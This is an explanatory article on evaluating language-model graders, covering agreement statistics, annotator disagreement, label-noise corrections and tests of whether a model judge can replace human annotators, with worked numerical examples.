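Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or a summary fluent. They picked the best judge by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well it filtered out unwanted outputs and estimated how common a property is. Judges picked the usual way, using ratings where people had to choose a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges picked using ratings where people could select all reasonable answers. In the fluency task, one measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo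 instead of Claude increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 31% is a worst case, and part of the experiment is a simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the team tried a range of assumptions about how often a rater who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. When raters rarely accepted both answers, comparing the full distributions of forced choices worked nearly as well as the team's own method. The models are also old, but newer ones still have to break ties and may not do it the way people do.

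If adding a "maybe" option is impractical, a project can instead collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use that sample to estimate the forced-choice matrix. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete data. However, raters have to think harder about each item when they must consider every answer.

### One label or a distribution of labels

When annotators still disagree, a project can reduce their labels to one value, or keep the distribution of labels and have the grader predict it.

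The best argument for combining annotators' labels into a single value starts with the fact that some disagreements are mistakes. It isn't useful for a grader to learn how often tired physicians overlook a sentence, and adjudication removes such mistakes. Adjudicators can also settle an ambiguous criterion by choosing one interpretation and writing it down. Many uses require a single decision in any case. A filter, for example, must either block an output or let it through.

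Estimating a distribution also requires many labels per item. If 80% of physicians would say "met", two random physicians disagree 32% of the time. If physicians are evenly divided, two disagree half the time. HealthBench usually has two labels per item, which is too few to tell these cases apart, whether or not the labels agree.

The case for keeping the full distribution of labels is strongest when annotators disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose that for each of 100 criteria, 60% of physicians would say "met". The model would score 100% under majority labels, but the average physician would give it 60%. Majority labels also count a grader as wrong whenever it agrees with the other 40%. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise point out that a benchmark that kept all the labels could distinguish a mistaken grader from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

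Language models can easily supply distributions because they compute a probability for every possible verdict before giving one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean of these probabilities consistently works better than the most likely verdict. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.35 to a 4 and 0.25 to a 5, the most likely score is 3 and the mean is 3.85. But the spread of a judge's probabilities may not match the spread of human opinion. As its title indicates, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* found a gap between the two for emotions.

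When a judge predicts that 50% of experts would say "met", the experts may be divided, or the judge may lack information about their views. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to distinguish these cases. More labels can reduce the judge's lack of information, called *epistemic* uncertainty, but not the disagreement among experts, called *aleatoric* uncertainty.

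Lail treats the judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, λ, which a regression estimates from labels already collected. If q is the share of experts that the judge expects to say "met", and c of the n experts asked so far did say it, the updated estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda q + c}{\lambda + n}$$

If a prediction of 80% "met" has the weight of five labels (λ = 5) and one of five experts answers "met", the combined estimate is (4 + 1)/10, or 50%. The same estimate based on 100 labels would leave far less ignorance about how experts split. Lail's method uses the total evidence, λ + n, where n is the number of expert labels, to divide the uncertainty about the next label into disagreement among experts and ignorance about how they split.

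To test this against a known truth, Lail described 500 biased three-sided dice to GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. The estimate of ignorance correlated with the real error (rank correlation 0.66) but hardly at all with how evenly the rolls were spread (0.08). The model's stated confidence was no help, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias and 15 when it gave the bias almost exactly.

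The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 annotators each decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Lail sent a tenth of the items for extra labels. Choosing the items with the most estimated ignorance reduced the error in the predicted distributions by 15.0 units, 83% more than the 8.2 units from choosing the same number of labels by total uncertainty.

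However, choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, a statistical tie with Lail's method. In the regression, the judge was about equally trustworthy on every pair, so the items differed in little besides their number of labels. A better test needs items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge and have many human labels each, but Lail knows of no public dataset with both.

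## What an agreement rate says about a grader

Projects usually summarize how well a grader's verdicts match the gold labels in one figure, such as "88% agreement with experts". An excellent grader and a useless one can both get that figure, because it also depends on how common each label is and how often the gold labels are wrong.

### Four measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct according to the gold labels. A constant grader, which answers "correct" every time, agrees with the labels on those 90. A selective grader accepts 85 of the 90 correct outputs and rejects 5 of the 10 incorrect ones, so it also agrees on 90.

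*Cohen's kappa*, the chance-corrected figure used earlier for the Japanese physicians, tells the two graders apart. Its general formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the raters would reach if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. For the constant grader, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. The selective grader, like the rater it is compared with, assigns "correct" 90 times (85 + 5), so $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The discrimination J has the same values in this example, 0 and 0.44.

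Unlike J, kappa changes with the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a J of 0.80 on any benchmark, but its kappa is 0.80 if half the outputs are correct and 0.59 if 90% are. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes an extreme case. The standard program for running RewardBench with judges always shows the better response in position A. A judge that picks A 95% of the time is then right 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. Every judge gets a kappa of 0 this way, however accurate. With the positions shuffled, the kappas of the paper's 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

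*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters and also for ordered scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels}}$$

Suppose two people label ten texts and disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. If half of their 20 labels are "yes", two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10/(20 × 19), or 0.53, and alpha is 0.62. If only 4 of the 20 are "yes", that probability falls to 0.34 and alpha falls to 0.41.

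The same thing happens in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 language models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The students agreed on 88% of labels about fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73. They agreed on 90% of labels about commercial issues, where "yes" was rare, but alpha was only 0.37. With so few positive cases, changing a single label can shift alpha a lot.

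*Rank correlation* measures whether two raters put items in the same order. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Suppose a person gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and a grader gives them 1, 2, 4 and 3. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. If the grader had given 1, 2, 3 and 4, tau would be a perfect 1, even though every score would be half the person's. Correlation does not measure severity, so judges with similar correlations can differ greatly in how harshly they score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

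### Agreement between people as a yardstick

It's hard to know whether a kappa of 0.7 is good enough, so many projects compare it with the agreement between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark whose judge looks for rule violations in model responses, the judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its judges' kappas fall within the range found between pairs of human experts, and argues that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale".

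There is a sensible argument behind this. Without a grader, the project would have hired another annotator, so it loses nothing by using a grader that is just as accurate. And if everyone's errors are independent, equal agreement does imply equal accuracy. Take two annotators who are each right 90% of the time on a yes/no label. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

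Suppose an expert gives the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, and a grader's errors are independent of the expert's. If the grader is right with probability g, the two agree at a rate of 0.9g + 0.1(1 − g). This is 82% if the grader is right 90% of the time, 86% if it is right 95% of the time, and 90% if it is never wrong.

The 82% is therefore the rate to expect from a grader about as good as one annotator, and a better grader should exceed it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an annotation pipeline agreed with three experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6%. If these were yes/no labels with independent errors, each expert would be correct about 96% of the time and the pipeline more than 99%.

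Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose each annotator is still wrong on 10% of items, but both get the same 6% wrong, perhaps because the guidelines misled them. They now disagree on 8% of items and agree on 92%. A perfect grader still agrees with each of them 90% of the time, so it looks worse than a person by this measure. A grader that repeats the shared mistakes and makes no others agrees with each annotator 96% of the time. In general, a perfect grader agrees with the annotators less often than they agree with each other whenever they share more than half of their mistakes.

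So we can't tell from the 95.7% agreement rate alone whether the pipeline is nearly perfect or makes the experts' common mistakes.

Nakamura and colleagues go further and conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when people and models differ. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28 and the models' was between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the students. When the team rewrote the labelling instructions for one study, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students.

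This is good evidence that vague instructions cause much of the disagreement, but weaker evidence that the models are accurate, because even a perfect grader would agree less with people on texts that people find hard. The students also worked without training or discussion, and the paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably have set a higher benchmark.

Even an automated grader as accurate as one annotator isn't a full substitute for a group of annotators. If the grader is harsh, it lowers every score in the benchmark, whereas a harsh annotator affects only the items they label, and a lenient colleague may offset the effect.

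### GDPval's grader

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, so Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the comparisons.

They score a verdict 1 if it favours the model, 0 if it favours the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between a human verdict H and an automated verdict A is the average of

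$$1 - |H - A|$$

so a tie against a clear preference counts as half an agreement. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The paper describes the grader as within 5% of human agreement, which makes the gap sound smaller than it is. Under this formula a coin flip scores exactly 50%, whatever the experts say. The experts are 20.8 points above the coin and the grader 15.7, about three quarters as far. If one ignores ties and assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that errors are independent, 70.8% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. The grader would then be right about 74% of the time, and a perfect one would agree with experts at a rate of 82%. (Experts may also differ in taste, in which case there is no single right answer to find.)

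Patwardhan and colleagues say they don't report kappa or alpha because their scores are ordinal. But alpha has a version for ordinal scores, and correcting for chance agreement would help here. Agreement was highest on the work of weak models, partly because experts seldom prefer it to human work. If experts preferred a model's work in only 10% of cases, with no ties, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with them 90% of the time.

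The grader did worse on outputs from capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favour their own responses. An average over all models hides this weakness, which matters most when someone uses the grader to compare the leading models. The agreement figures also exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader could not assess reliably, for instance because they required internet access. OpenAI still recommends expert comparison as the main method.

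### A grader that tracked the average of disagreeing experts

A grader can also agree with experts as a group when the experts barely agree with each other. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa et al., 2026) tested language models on German university exams in tax law. Its grader awards full or partial points for each legal statement that an answer should contain. Three people with a background in tax law graded 20 of these statements and gave identical scores on only three. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.367, so about 37% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the graded answers and the rest came from the people grading them.

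On 59 evaluations, however, the grader's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.718 with the average human score (95% interval 0.599 to 0.820). Averaging explains much of the contrast, since one person's slips and leniency partly cancel another's. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of three raters gives

$$\frac{3 \times 0.367}{1 + 2 \times 0.367} \approx 0.63$$

The average is therefore a much better reference than any single person, and a grader can agree closely with it even though the individual raters don't agree closely with one another. The ICC and the tau aren't exactly consistent, because they come from different numbers of evaluations and 20 statements are few for estimating an ICC.

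The tau supports using the grader to rank models, which is Wind and colleagues' main use for it. It doesn't support the absolute scores, since a grader that halved every mark would have the same tau. This affects their comparison with students, who averaged between 54% and 63% depending on the subject, while the team's own model scored between 13% and 49%. If the grader is stricter than the examiners were, that explains part of the gap. Wind and colleagues already treat the comparison only as context for other reasons, such as differences between the exams. The average difference between the human and automated scores on the 59 evaluations would show whether strictness is also a problem.

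### Judges that change rank with the benchmark

A good agreement rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and ranked them by kappa. MT-Bench contains pairs of chatbot conversations with experts' preferences, including ties. The others are JudgeBench, where the labels concern correctness, and RewardBench. Here are six of the judges, in order of their JudgeBench rank:

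| Judge | JudgeBench: rank (kappa) | MT-Bench: rank (kappa) | RewardBench: rank (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (0.875) | 2 (0.489) | 4 (0.879) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 (0.841) | 1 (0.511) | 1 (0.898) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 5 (0.715) | 17 (0.430) | 10 (0.834) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 6 (0.687) | 12 (0.441) | 3 (0.880) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 (0.545) | 3 (0.486) | 12 (0.826) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 (0.283) | 5 (0.465) | 17 (0.769) |

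Some of the movement in the rankings is noise. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges lie within 13.5 points of kappa, and neighboring judges are less than a point apart on average, so a small change in the sample could reorder many of them. The differences on JudgeBench are too large to explain this way. Llama is slightly better than Minimax at predicting which conversation experts prefer, but far worse at recognizing which answer is correct. A project that grades correctness would choose the worse of the two if it relied on MT-Bench. The team switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to make the judges comparable, and the ranking could change with full reasoning.

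Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. Gemini's raw agreement was 84.9%. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. The reported kappa is 0.51. Agreement figures are comparable only if they cover the same items, and kappa is probably lower here because it includes the items that people labelled as ties, while the raw figure leaves them out.

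### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these statistics comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It works as follows:

1. At least three annotators label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and so does the grader.
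2. The researcher sets one annotator aside. For every item, the researcher computes the share of the remaining annotators whose label the grader matches, and the same share for the annotator set aside. (With numerical scores, the distance from the others' scores replaces the share.)
3. The researcher counts how often the grader does at least as well as this annotator, $\rho^f$, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the grader, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
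4. A t-test checks whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The margin ε makes allowance for the lower cost of the grader. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each annotator and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.
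6. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators for whom the result is still significant. The grader passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The choice of margin ε can decide whether a grader passes. Suppose that on 100 items the grader is closer to the other experts 12 times, the expert set aside is closer 20 times, and they tie 68 times. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. With ε at 0.2, the grader has to beat 0.68, and it does so significantly (p ≈ 0.02). If the results for the other experts are similar, the grader passes even though it did worse than every expert. With ε at 0.1, it would fail (p ≈ 0.36).

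Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. Every model failed on every dataset but one when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3. Passing at the recommended settings therefore means that the grader is not much worse than one more annotator, and the researcher has to defend their choice of how much worse is acceptable.

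The test can still be stricter than the usual standard, which is that a grader should agree with experts about as often as they agree with one another. GPT-4o met that standard on MT-Bench, matching the majority label on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with one another on 66%. But neither GPT-4o nor any of the other five models passed the test with a simple prompt. The small sample, about 82 items per expert, may be part of the reason.

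A pass is also specific to the grader, the prompt and the task. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to grading student answers. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations did. With about 56 combinations tried per criterion, some of the passes may be luck, so a project that picks a combination this way should retest it on new answers. The test also depends on how many items each annotator labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each, which left the individual tests too weak for a meaningful winning rate. The paper instead reports the average of $\rho^f$ over all annotators, which doesn't depend on significance tests.

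Skewed labels can distort this test, just as they distort raw agreement. In one dataset, annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source text. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the only model that gave top scores about as often, and 87% of the time it was at least as close to the other annotators as the person set aside was. For the stronger models, the figure was around 45%. Mistral passed the test even though its scores across all aspects of the summaries had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving more weight to items with rare labels.

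Passing the test also doesn't show that the labels are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical labels, such as yes/no, the ideal grader under their test always reproduces the annotators' majority vote. In Krause and colleagues' study of retinal photographs, such a grader would have had a perfect score while missing every case that the specialists recognized only through discussion. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a later procedure, checks whether a panel that includes a language model agrees about as well as an all-human panel. In simulations, it accepted more of the valid replacements than earlier tests did, while accepting invalid ones at the same rate. But it also can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

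A project with adjudicated labels can avoid part of this problem by using them as the reference. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for when trusted labels exist, which compares how well the grader and the annotators match those labels. They set ε to 0 to show that a grader is better than people, not just an acceptable replacement.

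## How errors combine across two links

Many projects compare their grader with annotators but never with adjudicated labels, as OpenAI did in its published check of the HealthBench grader. If a separate study has measured how often such annotators match an expert panel, the two figures together give a wide range for how accurate the grader can be against the panel.

### A grader between 75% and 95%

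Suppose annotators label 1,600 chatbot answers as correct or incorrect. Their labels match the adjudicated labels on 90% of the answers, so 160 are wrong. The grader's labels match the annotators' on 85%, so they differ on 240. Nobody has compared the grader's labels with the adjudicated ones.

With only two possible labels, a grader that disagrees with a wrong annotator must be right, and one that agrees with a wrong annotator is wrong too. Let k be the number of annotator errors that the grader repeats. On the other 160 − k it disagrees with the annotators and is right. Its remaining disagreements, 240 − (160 − k) = 80 + k, are with correct labels, so there it is wrong. In total it makes

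$$k + (80 + k) = 80 + 2k$$

errors. The two agreement rates say nothing about k, which can be anything from 0 to 160.

| Annotator errors that the grader repeats | Grader's errors | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (all) | 400 | 75% |
| 136 | 352 | 78% |
| 80 (half) | 240 | 85% |
| 10 | 100 | 93.75% |
| 0 | 80 | 95% |

In general, if annotators match adjudication at rate a and the grader matches annotators at rate b, the grader's accuracy lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

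The 93.75% row assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the annotators' errors given the true label, and equally likely on correct and incorrect answers. The earlier formula for agreement with independent errors then gives the probability g that the grader is right:

$$0.9g + 0.1(1 - g) = 0.85, \quad\text{so}\quad g = \frac{0.75}{0.8} = 0.9375$$

A grader that reads the answers itself should disagree with the annotators more often when they are wrong, so it can easily be more accurate than the labels used to check it. Multiplying the two rates doesn't account for this. If the annotators are right on 90% of answers and the grader agrees with them on 85%, the product is 76.5%, and adding the 1.5% of answers on which the grader disagrees with a wrong annotator gives 78%. That figure would be right for a grader that copied the annotators' labels and then flipped 15% of them at random.

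In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) derived upper and lower bounds of this kind for classifiers. They also worked out how many imperfectly labelled test items are worth as much as one perfectly labelled item when the errors are independent. In this example, the number is about 3.4, based on the variances of the two accuracy estimates.

Label errors matter most when the grader is more accurate than the labels. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that email labels from user feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make. If a filter misfiles 0.5% of messages and the labels are wrong on 6%, the filter's measured error rate will be between 5.5% and 6.5%. Nearly all of that is label error, so a filter that made half as many mistakes would have a similar measured rate.

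### The matching bound for correlations

Suppose the labels are scores on a scale. The annotators' scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the panel's, and the grader's have a correlation of 0.8 with the annotators'. A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves that with correlations a and b on the two links, the end-to-end correlation lies within

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} = 0.72 \pm 0.26$$

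It can therefore be as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.98.

The proof rescales all scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then splits the panel's scores into a part that follows the annotators' scores and a remainder uncorrelated with them. It does the same for the grader's scores. The parts that follow the annotators contribute ab. The remainders contribute the square root multiplied by the correlation between them, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The low end would occur if, for example, the panel gave short answers more credit than the annotators did and the grader gave them less.

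Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*, proves an easier rule to remember, that the end-to-end shortfall from a perfect correlation is at most twice the sum of the shortfalls on the links. Here the limit is 2 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.6, so the end-to-end correlation is at least 0.4.

If the remainders are unrelated, the end-to-end correlation is the product, 0.72. The post shows that this is also the average over all the possibilities when nothing else is known. A comment under the post points out that something else usually is known. If the annotators and the grader both read the answers and make unrelated errors, their correlation of 0.8 is the product of the annotators' correlation with the panel, 0.9, and the grader's correlation with the panel, which is therefore 0.8/0.9, or 0.89.

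### The two-layer correction

Correcting a benchmark score for the grader's mistakes requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows in an appendix how to recover both when the human labels contain errors.

Let θ be the share of outputs that are correct. Annotators accept a share $s_H$ of the correct outputs and $\alpha_H$ of the incorrect ones. The grader accepts $s_G$ and $\alpha_G$. (Each s is a sensitivity, and each α is 1 minus a specificity.) Then

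$$\begin{pmatrix}P(\text{both accept})\\P(\text{only the grader accepts})\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}s_H&\alpha_H\\1-s_H&1-\alpha_H\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s_G\,\theta\\\alpha_G(1-\theta)\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector on the right splits the outputs that the grader accepts into correct and incorrect ones, and the matrix converts these into the annotators' verdicts. The left side is observable. If the annotators' error rates are known, inverting the matrix recovers the right side, unless the annotators' discrimination, $s_H - \alpha_H$, is 0.

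Suppose that in the running example the annotators accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. They accept 928 of the 1,600 answers. The grader accepts 814 of those, plus 126 that the annotators reject. Inverting the matrix gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}814\\126\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}900\\40\end{pmatrix}$$

so the grader accepts 900 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones. The annotators' own total shows how many answers are correct. If C are, then 0.9C + 0.1(1,600 − C) = 928, and C is 960. The grader's sensitivity is 900/960 and its specificity is 600/640, both 93.75%, and its J is 0.875. A project that took the annotators' labels as the truth would have calculated a sensitivity of 814/928 (88%), a specificity of 546/672 (81%) and a J of only 0.69.

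The method assumes that the grader's and the annotators' errors are independent given correctness. For instance, the grader must accept correct answers at the same rate whether annotators accepted or rejected them. The counts are not enough to confirm this, because a grader that repeats all 160 annotator errors could produce the same 814 and 126. Its sensitivity would be 750/960 (78%), its specificity 450/640 (70%) and its J 0.48, but the correction would still put both rates at 93.75%.

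Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one, and a correction by Staquet and colleagues uses the same algebra. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested the correction on simulated patients. When the tests' errors were independent, it recovered the true rates well, although it sometimes gave impossible values, above 1 or below 0, when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. It failed when the errors were substantially correlated. In one of the paper's clinical datasets, the correction raised the sensitivity of a cell test for precancerous lesions from 0.65 to 0.89, an increase that depends on the assumption of independent errors.

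The annotators' error rates also have to come from somewhere, normally a set of adjudicated outputs, and they bring their own uncertainty. Suppose the project wants the share of correct answers from the annotators' labels, corrected for their errors, and has 100 correct and 100 incorrect adjudicated answers. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the error rates alone contribute a standard uncertainty of

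$$\frac{1}{0.8}\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{100}+\frac{0.4^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} \approx 2.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Only more adjudication can reduce this error, not more annotator labels. Choi and colleagues didn't test the two-layer correction, since their experiments use multiple-choice exams with answer keys.

### Older tools that use repeated labels

A project team without an adjudicated set can still learn something about its annotators' errors by having several people label the same items. Statisticians and test developers have worked with such data for decades.

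The *correction for attenuation* comes from classical test theory, which treats each human score as a true score plus random error. The *reliability* ρ of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that even a grader that predicts every true score perfectly has a correlation of only √ρ with the human scores. Dividing an observed correlation by √ρ therefore estimates the correlation with the true scores. The step from 0.8 to 0.89 above applies this correction with √ρ = 0.9.

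To estimate ρ, a project needs at least two independent labels per item. Uto's data include ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners with two raters each. The raters' quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, averaged 0.50. The average of two such raters has a reliability of about (2 × 0.50)/(1 + 0.50), or 0.67, so a perfect grader would correlate with that average at √0.67, or 0.82. A grader as error-prone as one rater would correlate with it at 0.58, so a grader that reaches only 0.50, the agreement between raters, is less accurate than the single rater it would replace. Uto's own grader, built on the older language model BERT, had an average correlation of 0.57 with the human scores. Correcting for error in those scores gives 0.57/0.82, or about 0.70.

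A correlation ignores severity, as the previous examples of harsh graders showed. Test developers therefore also use the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE), which compares machine scores M with the estimated true scores T:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }(M-T)^2}{\text{variance of }T}$$

Nobody can observe T for a single essay, but both averages can be estimated, as Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) explain in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems in the presence of label noise*. Half the average squared difference between two raters' scores estimates the variance of one rater's error. If that variance is 0.4, the error in the average of two raters' scores has a variance of 0.2. Suppose the averaged human scores have a variance of 1.2, and the machine's average squared distance from them is 0.4. Subtracting 0.2 from both gives a true variance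 of 1.0 and a squared error of 0.2, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.2/1.0, or 0.80. Without the subtraction, the same calculation (known as R²) gives 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They evaluated one scoring system, with a true R² of 0.80, against groups of simulated raters who agreed closely or poorly. The system's R² against the raters' average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending only on the raters used, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

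PRMSE requires two scores on only a random subset of the responses. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 doubly scored responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 doubly scored responses and poor raters, some estimates were around 1.6, although a perfect system scores 1. A PRMSE above 1 is a sign that the subset is too small. Developers now apply the measure to language-model graders too, as in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026). Casabianca et al., who studied PRMSE on an English proficiency exam, report that no value is widely accepted as good enough for a grader.

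The standard tool for categories such as "met" and "not met" is the label-error model from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They developed it for patient records, where several clinicians record the same fact and nobody knows the right answer. The algorithm first guesses each true label, for example by majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to recompute the probability of each label, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. Raters who are often right have more influence on the result.

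It may seem odd that error rates can come out of this without a single known answer. Agreement among three raters is enough in a simple case. Suppose the project in the running example has two annotators, each right 90% of the time, who agree on 82% of answers, while the grader agrees with each of them on 85%. Rescale every rate p to 2p − 1, so that a coin toss scores 0. The agreement rates become 0.64 and 0.70. If all errors are independent and equally likely on both labels, each rescaled agreement is the product of the two raters' rescaled accuracies. The grader's is therefore

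$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.70}{0.64}} = 0.875$$

which means an accuracy of 93.75%. With only one annotator and the grader there is a single agreement rate and two unknown accuracies, so the method needs at least three raters. The grader can be one of them.

### When the grader and the annotators share errors

The correction for attenuation and PRMSE measure agreement with the "true score" of classical test theory, rather than with an expert panel. The true score is the average that infinitely many raters of the same kind would give. If ophthalmologists tend to miss the same tiny lesions in retinal photographs, the true score won't reflect those lesions either. Uto warns that raters' shared biases don't average out, so the labels contain more error than the formulas assume.

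The label-error model has the same weakness, because it counts the annotators' shared mistakes as evidence that both are reliable. The two annotators in the earlier example share most of their mistakes, so they agree on 92% of answers even though each is right on only 90%. If the grader still agrees with each of them on 85%, the calculation above gives an accuracy of 96% for the annotators and only 88% for the grader.

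People and graders can be expected to share some errors, for several reasons. A confident, well-organised reply with a wrong drug dose in the middle may get past both a hurried annotator and a language model. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labels from people and models, lists response length and presentation order among the influences on model judges, and both affect people too. Annotators and judges also often work from the same written criteria, so a misleading criterion can lead both to the same wrong verdict.

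Another reason is that a reward model trained on crowd preferences can learn the crowd's biases, and calibrating it on labels from a similar crowd won't reveal them. This applies much more to systematic errors than to random ones. Loukina and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on labels with random errors did as well as models trained on clean labels, and Cormack and Kołcz found filters that were more accurate than the labels they learned from.

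Errors can also coincide without any common bias because some items are harder. Suppose half of the 1,600 answers are easy enough that neither the annotators nor the grader gets any wrong. The annotators' 160 errors then all fall among the 800 hard answers, where the annotators are right 80% of the time and the grader agrees with them 70% of the time. Solving 0.8g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.70 gives the grader an accuracy of 83% on the hard answers and 92% overall, slightly below the 93.75% from the simple formula.

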